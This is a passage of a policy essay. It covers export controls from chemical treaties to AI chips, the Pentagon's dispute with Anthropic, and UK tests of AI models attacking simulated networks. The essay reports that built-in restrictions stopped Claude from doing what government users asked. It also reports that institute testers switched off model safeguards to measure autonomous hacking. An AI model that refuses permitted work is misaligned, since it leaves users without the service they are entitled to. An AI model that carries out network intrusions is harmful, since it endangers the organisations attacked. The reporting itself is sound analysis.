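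A ban on anti-satellite weapons faced obstacles besides verification. Reagan's covering letter, published by the Reagan Library (1984), also mentioned the variety of threats to satellites and the danger from Soviet satellites that could find targets for Soviet weapons. Those Soviet satellites gave the United States a reason to want an anti-satellite weapon, however well a ban could be checked. Two years later the White House urged Congress to lift a ban on testing one, calling the programme "a key, effective element of our deterrence" in a statement published by the Reagan Library (1986).

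Both countries stopped testing in the mid-1980s anyway. The Secure World Foundation suggests that this amounted to a norm against destructive tests, which lasted until China destroyed a satellite in 2007. Such a test leaves a cloud of debris that other countries can see from the ground, so they don't need inspections. Vaynman and Volpe recommend this approach, limiting what governments do rather than what they own, for technologies in the dead zone. Its weakness is that other governments learn of a violation only after it has happened. This norm also depended on the restraint of two governments, and China had made no commitment.

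### Chemical inspectors and trade secrets

Chemical plants pose the same detection problem as nuclear plants, but on a far larger scale. The nerve agent sarin and the common industrial liquid ethylene glycol are both clear and colourless. A plant with general-purpose equipment can switch between making harmless and lethal products. Chlorine, which disinfects drinking water, was one of the first poison gases of the First World War.

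In 1925 governments agreed not to use chemical or biological weapons in war. Other countries could check this on the battlefield, but governments could still make and keep the weapons. Negotiations on a complete ban on chemical weapons began in 1980, and Western governments insisted on mandatory inspections. After the Soviet Union accepted these in 1987, the argument shifted to inspecting civilian industry, which had thousands of plants and many trade secrets.

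The solution was managed access to any site, similar to what the IAEA's Additional Protocol later allowed. The chemical industry helped write the procedures. In many countries it already had government regulators in its plants, and by the 1990s its technology was so mature and widespread that a competitor would learn little from a visit. The treaty also restricts trade in some chemicals with countries that haven't joined, so companies had a commercial reason to want their governments to join.

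The Chemical Weapons Convention opened for signature in January 1993 and came into force in 1997. It sorts chemicals into three lists according to how much civilian use they have, so inspectors can concentrate on the few that have almost none. By 2023 its members had destroyed all the stockpiles they had declared. The treaty has been less successful against weapons that governments hide. Syria joined in 2013 and used sarin again in 2017, according to a joint investigation by the United Nations and the treaty's inspectorate. Any member can demand a short-notice inspection of a suspicious site in another country, but none did so in the treaty's first 25 years.

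The theory explains the form of this agreement well. Armies kept chemical weapons in specialised units, so inspectors looking for them would learn little about other forces. Inspections also posed a commercial risk, but governments could limit it with procedures much like those that had reassured West German nuclear companies.

### Why biological inspections failed

In November 1969, President Nixon unconditionally renounced biological weapons and promised to destroy the US stocks before any treaty required it, a reversal of the usual order (CISSM, 2019). The Biological Weapons Convention followed in 1972 and banned the development and possession of such weapons internationally.

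The drafters of the Biological Weapons Convention deliberately left out verification. The Soviet Union would not have accepted inspectors, and the United States saw little military value in the weapons, so it assumed that others had little reason to cheat. The Soviet Union went on to build an enormous secret programme, partly because its officials suspected that American defensive research was a cover for weapons work. Without inspections, neither government could easily have proved that it was complying.

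Vaynman and Volpe's suggestion that no treaty might have been better than the Biological Weapons Convention is hard to accept. The Soviet Union might well have built biological weapons anyway, and the ban gave other governments legal grounds to demand an end to the programme once Russia admitted to it in 1992. *The Shortcomings of Indeterminacy in Arms Control Regimes* (2017) also describes the convention as fundamentally flawed, but attributes the flaws to compromises that the great powers made for their own security during the Cold War.

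In 1995 the members began negotiating a protocol that would have added declarations and visits to laboratories. By then genetic engineering had become a large industry. A drug company's most valuable secret might be a strain or a process that an inspector could recognise at a glance, and American companies lobbied hard against intrusive visits. In July 2001 the United States rejected the draft, saying that it would not catch cheats and would put both commercial secrets and research on defence against biological weapons at risk. The review conference at the end of that year broke down over an American proposal to end the negotiations. Vaynman and Volpe date the failure to 2002, when the conference met again and settled for annual meetings.

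The American objections match the theory almost word for word. But European governments, which faced the same technology and similar commercial risks to their own large drug industries, had been ready to accept the protocol. The technology made a strong protocol hard to write, but the United States chose to abandon even a weak one. The convention still has no system for monitoring or enforcement, which Paxton and Yassif count among the reasons the risk of deliberate use remains.

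### Commercial satellites as munitions

A government can control its own companies' exports without a treaty or an inspector in a rival's laboratory, but it has to worry about foreign suppliers.

American companies built most of the world's communications satellites in the 1990s, and some customers launched them on cheap Chinese rockets. In February 1996 a Chinese rocket carrying a satellite built by the American company Loral crashed seconds after take-off. Insurers wanted an independent review of the cause. Engineers from Loral and another American manufacturer, Hughes, took part, and their findings reached China without a government licence. The fault was in the guidance system. American analysts could tell space rockets from missiles by then, but the knowledge that makes a space rocket more reliable can also make a missile more reliable.

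The Clinton administration had just moved the last commercial communications satellites from the State Department's munitions list to the Commerce Department's more lenient controls. After the affair, Congress moved them back, effective March 1999. The satellites and their parts now needed the same kind of licence as weapons, even if the buyer was a NATO ally. Loral later paid $20 million to settle the case, without admitting wrongdoing.

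European manufacturers saw an opportunity in the American rule, which was meant to keep technology from China. The French company Alcatel developed a satellite that it advertised as free of controlled American parts, and it won an order because of the rule. China launched one of these satellites in 2007.

The cost of the controls is disputed. The Aerospace Industries Association, a trade body, estimated that they cost American manufacturers 21 billion dollars between 1999 and 2009. In a government survey covering the middle of that period, the companies reported losing roughly 600 million dollars a year in foreign sales, less than a third of the association's annual average. Both figures depend on guessing which orders the companies would otherwise have won. The controls clearly hurt, but they cannot explain the whole of the American decline, because the market also collapsed after 2000,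 when several satellite telephone companies went bankrupt, and European competitors were improving anyway.

In 2013 Congress let the president relax the rules, and in November 2014 most commercial communications satellites returned to the Commerce Department's list. Military and intelligence satellites stayed on the munitions list, and the ban on sales to China remained. The industry had objected throughout, but the controls lasted fifteen years, partly because only Congress could undo them and few members wanted to look soft on China.

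### Encryption becomes an ordinary product

Vaynman and Volpe leave encryption out of their data because a cipher is not a weapon, but American law listed strong encryption software as a munition until 1996. Companies could export encryption products freely only if the key, the secret number that unlocks a message, was short enough for intelligence agencies to guess.

For most software the practical limit was 40 bits, or about a trillion possible keys. Each extra bit doubles the number, so a 56-bit key is 65,536 times harder to guess than a 40-bit one. In 1995 a French researcher broke a 40-bit key from Netscape's web browser in eight days, using computers at his own and nearby institutions. The limit had suited intelligence agencies, but a 40-bit key could no longer protect a credit card number from a determined student.

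The controls were also easy to get round. In 1991 the American programmer Phil Zimmermann wrote PGP, a free program for encrypting e-mail, which soon spread abroad over the internet. Prosecutors investigated him for three years and then dropped the case. His supporters meanwhile published the program's source code as a book, which anyone could legally export, and volunteers in Europe scanned it back into a computer.

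The Clinton administration first proposed a compromise in which the government, or a third party it trusted, would hold a copy of every key. Companies thought foreign customers would never buy such a product, and civil liberties groups at home objected. In November 1996 the president moved commercial encryption from the munitions list to the Commerce Department. Companies could now export 56-bit products if they promised to develop a way of recovering keys. In 1998 the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a civil liberties group, built a machine for less than $250,000 that broke a 56-bit key in under three days. In January 2000 the government allowed exports of any key length to most private customers after a single technical review. It kept restrictions on sales to foreign governments and to countries under embargo.

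Law enforcement and intelligence agencies had a serious case for controlling strong encryption, because it protects criminals and foreign armies and the agencies had lost access to messages they used to be able to read. But the controls could keep encryption from criminals and foreign armies only if nobody outside the United States could write or copy the software. A program can be copied in seconds, whereas building a communications satellite takes a large company and years of work, which is why denying American satellites to China had some effect for a time. By the late 1990s banks and online shops also needed strong encryption for ordinary business, so the encryption controls had opponents with far more money and influence than the satellite makers.

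Because of the controls, American software companies had to maintain a weak version of their products for foreign customers, and they lost some of those customers to foreign competitors. In 2015, after the rules had gone, researchers found that many websites and browsers still contained the old export-grade encryption, and that an attacker could trick them into using it. The flaw affected Americans as well as the foreigners for whom the weak version had been designed.

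## AI chips become controlled exports, 2022 to 2026

Unlike encryption software, advanced AI chips were hard to copy. Only a few factories in the world could make them when the American government began to restrict their export in 2022.

Nvidia was founded in 1993 to make graphics chips for PC games. Drawing a game scene means doing the same simple arithmetic for many points at once, and training a neural network turned out to need similar work. In 2012 researchers at the University of Toronto used Nvidia chips to create AlexNet, a program that learned to recognise what was in a photograph (ABC News, *What to know about Nvidia, its chips and US export policy*, 2026). Nvidia then moved its investment towards AI, and Chinese internet companies became important customers for its data-centre chips. In August 2022 the US government told Nvidia that it would need a licence to sell its fastest chips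 to China. According to Fortune (2023), this put 400 million dollars of quarterly sales at risk.

### Why the rule went by speed

A general rule followed on 7 October 2022. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022) set out the government's worries about China's military use of advanced computing to speed up decisions and logistics, run autonomous systems, radar and jamming, and do the calculations for designing nuclear weapons and hypersonic missiles. The bureau also cited mass surveillance.

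American law already restricted exports for weapons programmes, but mostly where the seller knew what the buyer intended. The bureau argued that this was hard to know in China, because the country's policy of "military-civil fusion" removes barriers between civilian companies and the arms industry. It was discussing help for Chinese chip factories, but the argument applies equally to the chips. So the rule required a licence to send a fast enough chip to anybody in China, whatever the seller knew about the buyer's plans, and officials would normally refuse it.

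The rule also restricted the machines used to make advanced chips, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Commerce Implements New Export Controls on Advanced Computing and Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2022). Without this restriction, Chinese factories could have replaced the missing imports much sooner.

### A threshold and a chip built to miss it

A chip needed a licence in 2022 only if it met two tests. It had to exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes a second or more, which matters because developers train a large model on thousands of chips working together. It also had to score at least 4,800 when the bureau multiplied its speed, in trillions of operations a second, by the bit length of the numbers it works on. A chip that does 300 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers scores 300 × 16 = 4,800.

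Nvidia's A100 met both tests. It does 312 trillion operations a second, which gives it a score of 4,992, and it exchanges data at exactly 600 gigabytes a second. Within weeks Nvidia was offering Chinese customers the A800, which had the same score but exchanged data at only 400 gigabytes a second. According to The Express Tribune, an Nvidia spokesperson told Reuters that buyers could not reprogram it to go faster. Nvidia made a similar version of its next chip, the H100, and called it the H800. SemiAnalysis, a chip research firm, wrote that the changes barely affected performance on real AI work and that hundreds of thousands of the two chips had gone to China.

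In October 2023 the Bureau of Industry and Security dropped the data-rate test. Any data-centre chip with a score of at least 4,800 now needed a licence, including the A800. But a customer could still have bought a larger number of slower chips. The bureau's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) therefore added a second test, which covered chips with a score of at least 1,600 and a "performance density" of at least 5.92. Density is the score divided by the chip's area in square millimetres. The A100's area is 826 square millimetres, which gives a density of about 6.0. If Nvidia had cut the design in half, each half would have scored only 2,496 but would still have needed a licence, because its density would still have been 6.0. Old, inefficient chips have low densities, so the bureau could leave them unrestricted.

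The bureau also created a tier with lighter rules for somewhat weaker data-centre chips. This tier began at a score of 2,400 with a density of 1.6, or 1,600 with a density of 3.2. Exporters had to notify the bureau 25 days before shipping such chips to China. The same procedure covered the fastest gaming chips. CSET, a technology policy centre at Georgetown University, cited Nvidia's RTX 4090 graphics card as an example. Nvidia soon released a slightly slower version for China.

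| Chip | Data rate (gigabytes a second) | Score | Density | Caught in 2022? | Caught in 2023? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 600 | 4,992 | 6.0 | Yes | Yes |
| A800 | 400 | 4,992 | 6.0 | No | Yes |
| H20 | 900 | 2,368 | 2.9 | No | No |
| H200 | 900 | 15,832 | 19.4 | Yes | Yes |

The scores are calculated from Nvidia's published specifications. The H20 and H200 came out later, so their entries show how the 2022 tests would have treated them.

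Rhodium Group's *All In US Places a Big Bet with October 17 Controls* (2023) interpreted the revision as a warning to chip designers that special versions for China weren't worth making, because regulators would update the rules to cover them. Nvidia still designed the H20 for China, with a score just under 2,400 and a density low enough to avoid the other limits.

### The H20 and the revenue-sharing deal

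The H20 was a poor chip for training large models, but its memory was faster than the H100's. Memory speed matters a great deal for running a trained model, and the 2023 thresholds did not measure it.

In April 2025 the Trump administration told Nvidia that the H20 would need a licence too, because it might end up in a Chinese supercomputer. Nvidia took a charge of 4.5 billion dollars, largely for stock it could no longer sell. In July officials said they would grant licences after all. In August Nvidia and AMD, its main American competitor, agreed to give the government 15 per cent of the revenue from the licensed sales.

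American law forbids charging a fee for an export licence, and the Constitution forbids taxes on exports, so critics doubted that the deal was legal. The deal also made the security argument harder to believe, because a payment to the Treasury would not reduce any danger the H20 posed in a Chinese supercomputer. Little money changed hands, because Chinese officials questioned whether the H20 was secure and discouraged companies from buying it.

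### Permission to sell the H200

In December 2025 President Trump said that Nvidia could sell the H200 to approved customers in China if the United States received 25 per cent of the proceeds, which he called a tariff. Eight months earlier, his administration had begun to require licences for the H20. The H200 is almost seven times as fast as the H20 by the bureau's measure.

The best defence of the decision is that Nvidia's newer Blackwell and Vera Rubin chips stayed off limits. The bureau set the 2022 threshold just below the A100, then a leading data-centre chip. If the aim is to keep China a certain distance behind, the threshold has to rise as American chips improve, and by late 2025 the H200 was a generation old. Jeffrey Kessler, the bureau's head, said in January 2026 that export controls "should evolve with changes in technology". But Chinese developers can do more with an H200 than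 with an A100, however fast the newest American chip is, and the military uses that the bureau listed in 2022 were still as dangerous.

That month the bureau stopped refusing applications by default and began reviewing them case by case. According to EconoTimes' *U.S. Records Show Approvals for More Than 879,000 AI Chips for China* (2026), sellers had to show that the exports would not leave American customers short of chips, that the Chinese buyer had screening and compliance procedures, and that the chips had been independently tested in the United States.

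### 879,868 approvals

On 19 November 2026 the House Foreign Affairs Committee voted to publish normally confidential licensing records. The committee's *Chairman Brian Mast Exercises Legislative Authority to Publicly Release AI Chip License* (2026) called the release the most detailed disclosure in the history of the Export Control Reform Act. Nvidia and AMD had asked to sell more than 3.4 million chips to companies with Chinese ties. By 11 May 2026 the bureau had approved 879,868 of those chips across 21 applications, according to ABC News' *Treasury secretary says no further restrictions needed for Nvidia chip exports* (2026).

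| Buyer, including subsidiaries | Nvidia chips | AMD chips |
|---|---|---|
| Tencent | 75,000 | 75,000 |
| ByteDance | 75,000 | 75,000 |
| Alibaba | 75,000 | – |
| DiDi | – | 75,000 |
| Kuaishou | – | 75,000 |
| Baidu | 43,000 | – |
| BYD | 4,000 | – |
| All other approvals | 307,868 for both makers together | |

Seven of these entries are for exactly 75,000 chips. That looks more like a standard ceiling than a judgement of how many chips each company needed for civilian work.

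The bureau's tables list the transactions as "Approved, not shipped". Li (2026), in *US licenses widen Nvidia H200 access in China, but shipments remain minimal*, reported that deliveries were still negligible in mid-July. Nvidia then sold $2.4 billion worth of licensed chips to China in its third quarter, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia Stops Selling AI Chips to China Despite US Approval* (2026). If each chip cost about $30,000, which is only a plausible guess, that would be 80,000 chips, or about a tenth of the number approved.

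Critics also attacked how the bureau had made its decisions. Three people with knowledge of the matter told The Information, a technology news site, that Kessler had pressed his staff to speed up the H200 licences. Two of them said he had told staff to approve some exports over the objections of other departments (Stanciuc, 2026, *Nvidia H200 sales to China were fast-tracked by a top US official*). A spokesperson for the bureau replied that several agencies take part in each decision. Both statements could be true, since an official can consult other agencies and then overrule them.

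Nvidia said that the process took more than half a year and that the approvals came with strict conditions. Stacy Rasgon, an analyst at the research firm Bernstein, pointed out that officials had approved only about one chip in four, according to Inquisitr's *House panel details 879,868 approved Nvidia and AMD chips for China* (2026). That approval rate is a fair answer to the charge that the bureau approved everything, but it is weaker evidence of how carefully officials looked at the buyers, because a company can ask for more chips than it expects to get.

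### What a licence can establish about use

Inspectors can measure how far uranium has been enriched by taking a sample, but they cannot tell from examining an H200 chip whether it was used to train a shopping assistant or simulate a warhead. If the Chinese government allows it, American officials can visit a buyer to check that the chips are where the licence says they should be, though such a visit does not show what the chips have been used to compute. Since 2022 the bureau has been able to blacklist companies whose government blocks these visits for long enough.

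Knowing who bought the chips also does little to identify who uses them. Alibaba, Tencent and Baidu all rent out computing power, so the user may be a company that the licence does not mention.

All three, along with the carmaker BYD, are on the Pentagon's 2026 list of companies it says have links to the Chinese military. Together they account for 272,000 of the approved chips, or 31 per cent. Chris McGuire, a former US official, said this cast doubt on whether the Commerce Department had done any serious security review. In the bureau's partial defence, the Pentagon added some of the buyers only after they had received their licences, and the list mainly affects the Pentagon's own contracts. A listed company may still want most of its chips for advertising and chatbots.

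Still, the new policy relied on sellers' knowledge of what Chinese customers would do, which the bureau had called unreliable in 2022. Every application from Nvidia and AMD rated the risk of diversion as "low", according to the committee. Nvidia's applications named two firms, Maginfra and New Matrix, that Brian Mast, the committee's Republican chairman, described as suspected smuggling fronts. *The New York Times* found that the firms had empty offices and ties to sanctioned companies. Mast said it would be a tremendous concern if the bureau had approved sales to them, but he did not say that it had.

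### Nvidia's halt and Beijing's limits

Nvidia announced on 17 November 2026 that it had stopped shipping these chips to China, although it still had licences. *Nvidia halts China AI chip shipments despite US approval* (Betz, 2026) reported that the company had also left Chinese data-centre revenue out of its forecast for the next quarter.

American politics probably contributed to the halt, but for most of 2026 the Chinese government had already kept the trade well below what American licences allowed. Patrick Moorhead, an industry analyst, told CNBC that sales had been small because Beijing had not authorised imports. Earlier that month, according to Stanciuc, H200s were piling up in Hong Kong awaiting Chinese approval.

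### Smuggling, rented chips and location checks

Chinese companies can also get computing power without a licence. Smugglers bring restricted chips into China, though outsiders know little about the scale of this trade. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, estimated in 2025 that between 10,000 and several hundred thousand of these chips had entered the country this way in 2024, with a central estimate of 140,000.

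The 2023 revision stopped Chinese companies from buying controlled chips through their foreign subsidiaries, but CSET noted at the time that they could still legally rent chips in other companies' data centres abroad. The bureau did not close this gap until 16 November 2026. By then the United States was investigating Megaspeed, a Singapore company that rents computing power to Chinese firms, over the possible diversion of Nvidia chips.

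The scandal revived several bills in Congress. One, the Chip Security Act, would require companies to track advanced chips, according to The Korea Times' *China's access to Nvidia chips in doubt as curbs gain traction* (2026). On 30 November Nvidia said it would require the smaller cloud companies that rent out its chips to use a tool to verify their users' identities and locations, according to *Nvidia touts new export control as Huang readies for US Congress hearings* (2026). Ten days earlier, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had said that no further restrictions were necessary.

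Location checks could reveal that a chip has moved from Singapore to Shenzhen, but not what it is being used for. They also have a commercial cost. When Chinese regulators summoned Nvidia in July 2025 to explain supposed security risks in the H20, they cited American proposals to build tracking into exported chips.

### Whether the controls have worked

Supporters of the controls say they buy time by keeping Chinese developers short of computing power, and the evidence for a shortage is fairly good. In June 2025 Kessler told Congress that Huawei, China's leading AI chip company, could make at most 200,000 AI chips that year. He had a reason to give a low figure, and Chinese output has probably grown since. Within six months of the December decision, his bureau had approved the export of more than four times that many American chips, and their makers had asked to sell 17 times as many. These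 requests suggest a shortage, because companies do not usually seek permission to export millions of chips that their customers can easily replace at home.

Both sides cite DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company whose cheap and capable models surprised American investors in January 2025. It reported training their base model on only 2,048 H800s. Opponents of the controls conclude that scarcity led Chinese engineers to use chips more efficiently. Supporters answer that Nvidia had designed the H800 to fall outside the 2022 rule, and that DeepSeek's founder had said chip restrictions, not money, were his main problem. The supporters' argument is stronger, because what DeepSeek achieved with chips sold through a loophole is weak evidence of how controls without that loophole would work.

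There is much less evidence that the controls limit military use, which is their stated purpose. A weapons laboratory needs far fewer chips than a company training a frontier model, and it can use older chips, smuggled chips or those of a friendly internet company. CSET called the effect on China's military "an open question" in 2023, and the chip shortages at DeepSeek and Alibaba do not resolve it. The controls may still affect the military indirectly if Chinese forces come to depend on large models that commercial companies train.

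American companies have lost sales to the controls, but the losses have been bearable so far. Nvidia lost billions of dollars in sales, yet by October 2026 its share price had risen more than 1,300 per cent since ChatGPT's launch in November 2022, a few weeks after the first rule. Rasgon called the H200 shipments to China "a rounding error" compared with the whole market. The American satellite makers had no similar boom at home to make up for their lost orders.

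The more serious objection is that the controls help Chinese chipmakers. During the first round of public comments, a member of Congress passed on a warning that foreign products, including Chinese ones, would replace American ones. The Bureau of Industry and Security replied that it shared the concern about unequal treatment of American companies. Chinese experts made the same prediction in Global Times' *Washington uses Nvidia's Huang as political leverage to expand tech restrictions* (2026), though a state newspaper has an interest in discouraging controls. Nvidia has long argued that selling to China keeps Chinese developers dependent on American technology.

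Beijing's limits on the H200 count against Nvidia's argument as it applies now. The American government allowed the sales and Chinese companies apparently wanted the chips, but the Chinese government limited purchases, most likely to protect the market for domestic chips. More generous American licensing would not have changed that decision. It might have in 2022, before Chinese officials had seen the American government cut off the A100, the A800 and the H20 in turn. But they had wanted a domestic chip industry long before any of these rules, so the controls probably sped up an existing policy.

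The reversals since April 2025 have served neither strategy well. Customers will not stay dependent on a supplier that keeps changing its policy, as the United States found when it stopped signing enrichment contracts in 1974. Denial is also much less effective if the government keeps licensing exceptions.

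## AI models become a security matter, 2022 to 2026

OpenAI released ChatGPT as a consumer product in November 2022, less than two months after the first general rule on AI chips. Until January 2024, the company's usage policy prohibited customers from using its models for "military and warfare". In March 2026, the Pentagon declared Anthropic, which makes a rival chatbot, a supply chain risk after it refused to let the armed forces use its model for all lawful purposes.

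### From bans to contracts

When OpenAI removed the reference to warfare from its usage policy, it kept a ban on developing weapons. Meta's licence for its downloadable Llama models also forbade military use. In November 2024 Reuters reported that researchers linked to the Chinese army had built a military tool on Llama, and days later Meta opened the models to American defence agencies and their contractors. In 2018, after its staff protested against a contract to analyse drone footage, Google promised not to build AI for weapons. It withdrew that promise in February 2025. That summer the Pentagon signed agreements worth up to 200 million dollars each with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI.

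The companies wanted the business, and several argued that democracies should not fall behind China. A ban on military use was also hard to define, because these products are foundation models, which developers train on broad data and then adapt to many tasks. Hickey (2024), in *The GPT Dilemma*, looked for the stage at which civilian and military versions begin to differ. The same data, algorithms and chips serve both. A model that helps doctors with diagnoses could help medics sort the wounded on a battlefield, and one that answers customers' questions could sift intelligence reports. Most of the cost of conversion comes at the end, when somebody has to connect the model to military equipment and test it, and the model itself may not need to change.

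The American government adopted the idea before it settled on a policy. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 defined a "dual-use foundation model" partly by its potential to help people make weapons or attack computer networks, and required companies to report on the training and testing of the largest ones. In January 2025 his administration also placed export controls on the weights of the most capable closed models. Weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and anyone who has them can run the model. The Trump administration revoked Biden's order that month and scrapped the export rule in May, before companies had to comply. In mid-2025 the government was buying frontier models for the armed forces but placed few special controls on them.

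### Anthropic's two limits

American intelligence and defence agencies had used Anthropic's model, Claude, since 2024, according to the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). From March 2025 the Pentagon had a version called Claude Gov. Its terms were looser than the public ones and allowed offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence, but not mass surveillance of Americans or "lethal autonomous warfare". Those two limits were in force when the Pentagon gave the company a Top Secret clearance after 18 months of vetting.

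The limits were only contractual, and Anthropic was relying on its customer's word, as Canada had with the CIRUS reactor. Anthropic could not see the Pentagon's prompts, and once the Pentagon or a contractor had installed a model, the company could not change it or switch it off.

In autumn 2025 the Pentagon and Anthropic discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, a new Pentagon platform. The Pentagon asked Anthropic to replace its restrictions with a clause allowing "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept two, on autonomous warfare and surveillance. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous warfare, where a mistake could be grave, and that AI makes possible kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address. He also offered several times to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

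Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, met Amodei on 24 February 2026. He called Anthropic's concerns "understandable" and gave the company three days to accept the clause. He said that if it refused, he would either designate it a supply chain risk or obtain Claude without the limits by using the Defense Production Act, a law that can compel companies to supply essential goods. Anthropic publicly refused on 26 February.

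The next day President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, giving those that depended on them up to six months to do so. Hegseth announced that no company doing business with the armed forces could conduct "any commercial activity" with Anthropic. In early March he formally designated it a supply chain risk under two laws. More than a hundred business customers contacted the company in alarm, and it expected to lose billions of dollars in revenue that year if the measures stood.

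### The argument over who decides

The government's case starts from the principle that elected governments, not companies, make military decisions, and Amodei accepted that principle. Hegseth said that Anthropic wanted a veto over operations. Emil Michael, the under secretary who negotiated with the company, said its leaders had suggested at a December meeting that officials could call for permission when they needed an exception, an arrangement no commander could sensibly depend on. Michael also wrote that an Anthropic executive had questioned a contractor about Claude's use in a military operation, and that this made him doubt whether the software would keep working. Press reports in the court record identify the operation as the January raid that captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro.

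Anthropic answers that it never tried to stop an operation, and that Amodei had told the Pentagon he had no objection to that use. It sees the designation as punishment for a contract disagreement. Its best evidence is what officials did. They threatened to compel the company to provide its services because they were essential, which is hard to reconcile with calling it a danger. On 4 March, a day after Hegseth signed the designation, Michael sent Amodei new contract language and wrote that they were "very close". In April, according to news reports, the National Security Agency began using Anthropic's newer model, Mythos.

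The government's principle is a good reason to reject Anthropic's terms and buy from another vendor, and Hegseth had told Amodei that others were available. It is a much weaker reason to tell thousands of contractors to cut all ties with the company. The government retreated from that position in court. According to *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk “Designation”*, a law firm's summary, the government's lawyers said the designation under the first law would not stop contractors from using Claude for work unrelated to the Pentagon.

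### How two courts disagreed

Anthropic had to sue in two places, because Congress gave the appeals court in Washington sole authority to review decisions under one of the laws. Judge Rita Lin, in San Francisco, suspended the measures in March and struck down most of them on 27 August. The appeals court refused in April to suspend the second designation and upheld it on 25 September by two votes to one. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) describes the opinion in detail.

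| | District court, 27 August | Appeals court, 25 September |
|---|---|---|
| Measures reviewed | Trump's ban, Hegseth's order to contractors, and the designation under section 3252 | The designation under a supply chain law of 2018 |
| The risk the law covers | An "adversary" may sabotage or subvert a system | "Any person" may "manipulate" a product so as to deny its function |
| Need for a hostile motive | Yes | No |
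| Why the Pentagon acted | To punish public criticism | Because Anthropic refused a contract term |
| Lack of advance notice | Unlawful | Harmless at most, since Anthropic could object afterwards |

The wording of the laws explains much of the difference. Under the older law, Lin asked whether Anthropic was likely to act as a saboteur, and found no evidence that it was. Under the newer law, Judge Gregory Katsas held that the definition "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". He wrote that the court had "no quarrel" with Lin's conclusions about the older, narrower law.

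But the laws do not explain why the judges disagreed about the Pentagon's motive. Lin relied on a memorandum in which Michael wrote that the risk had grown as the company behaved in an "increasingly hostile manner through the press". The appeals court held that the Pentagon would not accept the contract limits, whatever Anthropic said about regulating AI. The timing somewhat supports the appeals court's view, since Hegseth tied his threat to the contract clause two days before Amodei publicly refused. Lin's view is more convincing for the wider measures, because buyers who merely dislike a clause do not usually announce a boycott and accuse the seller of arrogance.

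Lin and the appeals court also assessed the technical risk differently. Lin stressed that Anthropic could not alter a model after delivery and that the Pentagon tested each new one before using it. The appeals court considered later versions, which Anthropic would train and could make more restrictive. It wrote that the Pentagon could not use AI systems that stay "trapped in amber". The majority worried about models "shutting down unexpectedly" during operations (Reuters, *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic*, 2026). The court also noted that built-in restrictions had more than once stopped Claude from doing what government users asked (Stanciuc, *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic*, 2026). One known case involved the Centers for Disease Control, which was using the ordinary commercial version.

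Testing could reduce this risk, but government lawyers told Lin that models are "so staggeringly enormous and opaque" that the Pentagon cannot check them as it would hardware, NPR's *Judge says Pentagon's measures against Anthropic were 'illegal and baseless'* (2026) reports. This worry is reasonable, but it applies to every supplier. The government conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model, so its only objection specific to Anthropic was that it distrusted the company.

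Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson, who dissented, concluded from neighbouring words in the 2018 law, such as "sabotage", that "manipulate" meant deceptive acts. Anthropic had stated its restrictions openly. She warned that the next supplier would face the same choice between the Pentagon's terms and a designation. Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, also criticised the majority for relying on a dictionary when Congress's own statements pointed to a different kind of threat.

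On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the defence secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, Morse (2026) thought in late November that the court would probably agree, because it had reversed rulings for the executive in three major cases since 2018. There had been no further ruling by then, so the designation under the 2018 law still kept Claude out of the Pentagon's systems, while Lin's order had lifted the ban at most other agencies.

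### What the cyber tests found

The dispute was about what the armed forces might do with a general-purpose model. The clearest public measure of what such models can do comes from Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body called the AI Safety Institute until February 2025. It builds simulated computer networks, called "ranges", to test whether a model can carry out an attack from start to finish. In April 2026 Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete a range that imitated a small, weakly defended company.

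The institute then built harder ranges in consultation with Britain's National Cyber Security Centre. The hardest, Zero Energy, has stronger security controls, and its designers did not deliberately leave a way in. The AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), published on 1 December, reports that both OpenAI models succeeded without human help in every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs, and the fastest took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost about $50 in computing, according to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026).

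Twelve runs is a small sample. A model that succeeds 78 per cent of the time would succeed in all twelve about one time in twenty. The network also had no security staff watching it, and a setup mistake gave the models a head start. They might do worse against a company whose staff noticed the intrusion and cut off access. If GPT-5.6 Sol faced the same setup, though, it had the same advantages, so they are unlikely to explain the whole difference between the models.

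The institute had also switched off the safeguards that make the public versions refuse such work. Ordinary customers can't do this, but the safeguards are less of an obstacle to a government, which may negotiate its own terms, as the Pentagon did for Claude, or to a thief who steals the weights.

Other tests show a large but uneven improvement. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports results from a set of challenges on real software and hardware:

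| Difficulty | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 14% | 63% |
| Medium | 15% | 30% |
| Hard | 17% | 39% |
| Elite | 0% | 0% |

GPT-6 Astra at least doubled the success rate at every level except the top one. The difficulty labels are only a rough guide, since both models did better on "hard" challenges than on "medium" ones. In September OpenAI had given GPT-6 Astra the company's first "Critical" rating for cyber risk, which means a model can find and exploit unknown weaknesses in well-protected systems without step-by-step guidance (Mathrubhumi, 2026). Governments maintain specialised military and intelligence units to do that work. After the December results, the National Cyber Security Centre told organisations to reassess their resilience, according to *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026).

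### Why defence and attack need the same skill

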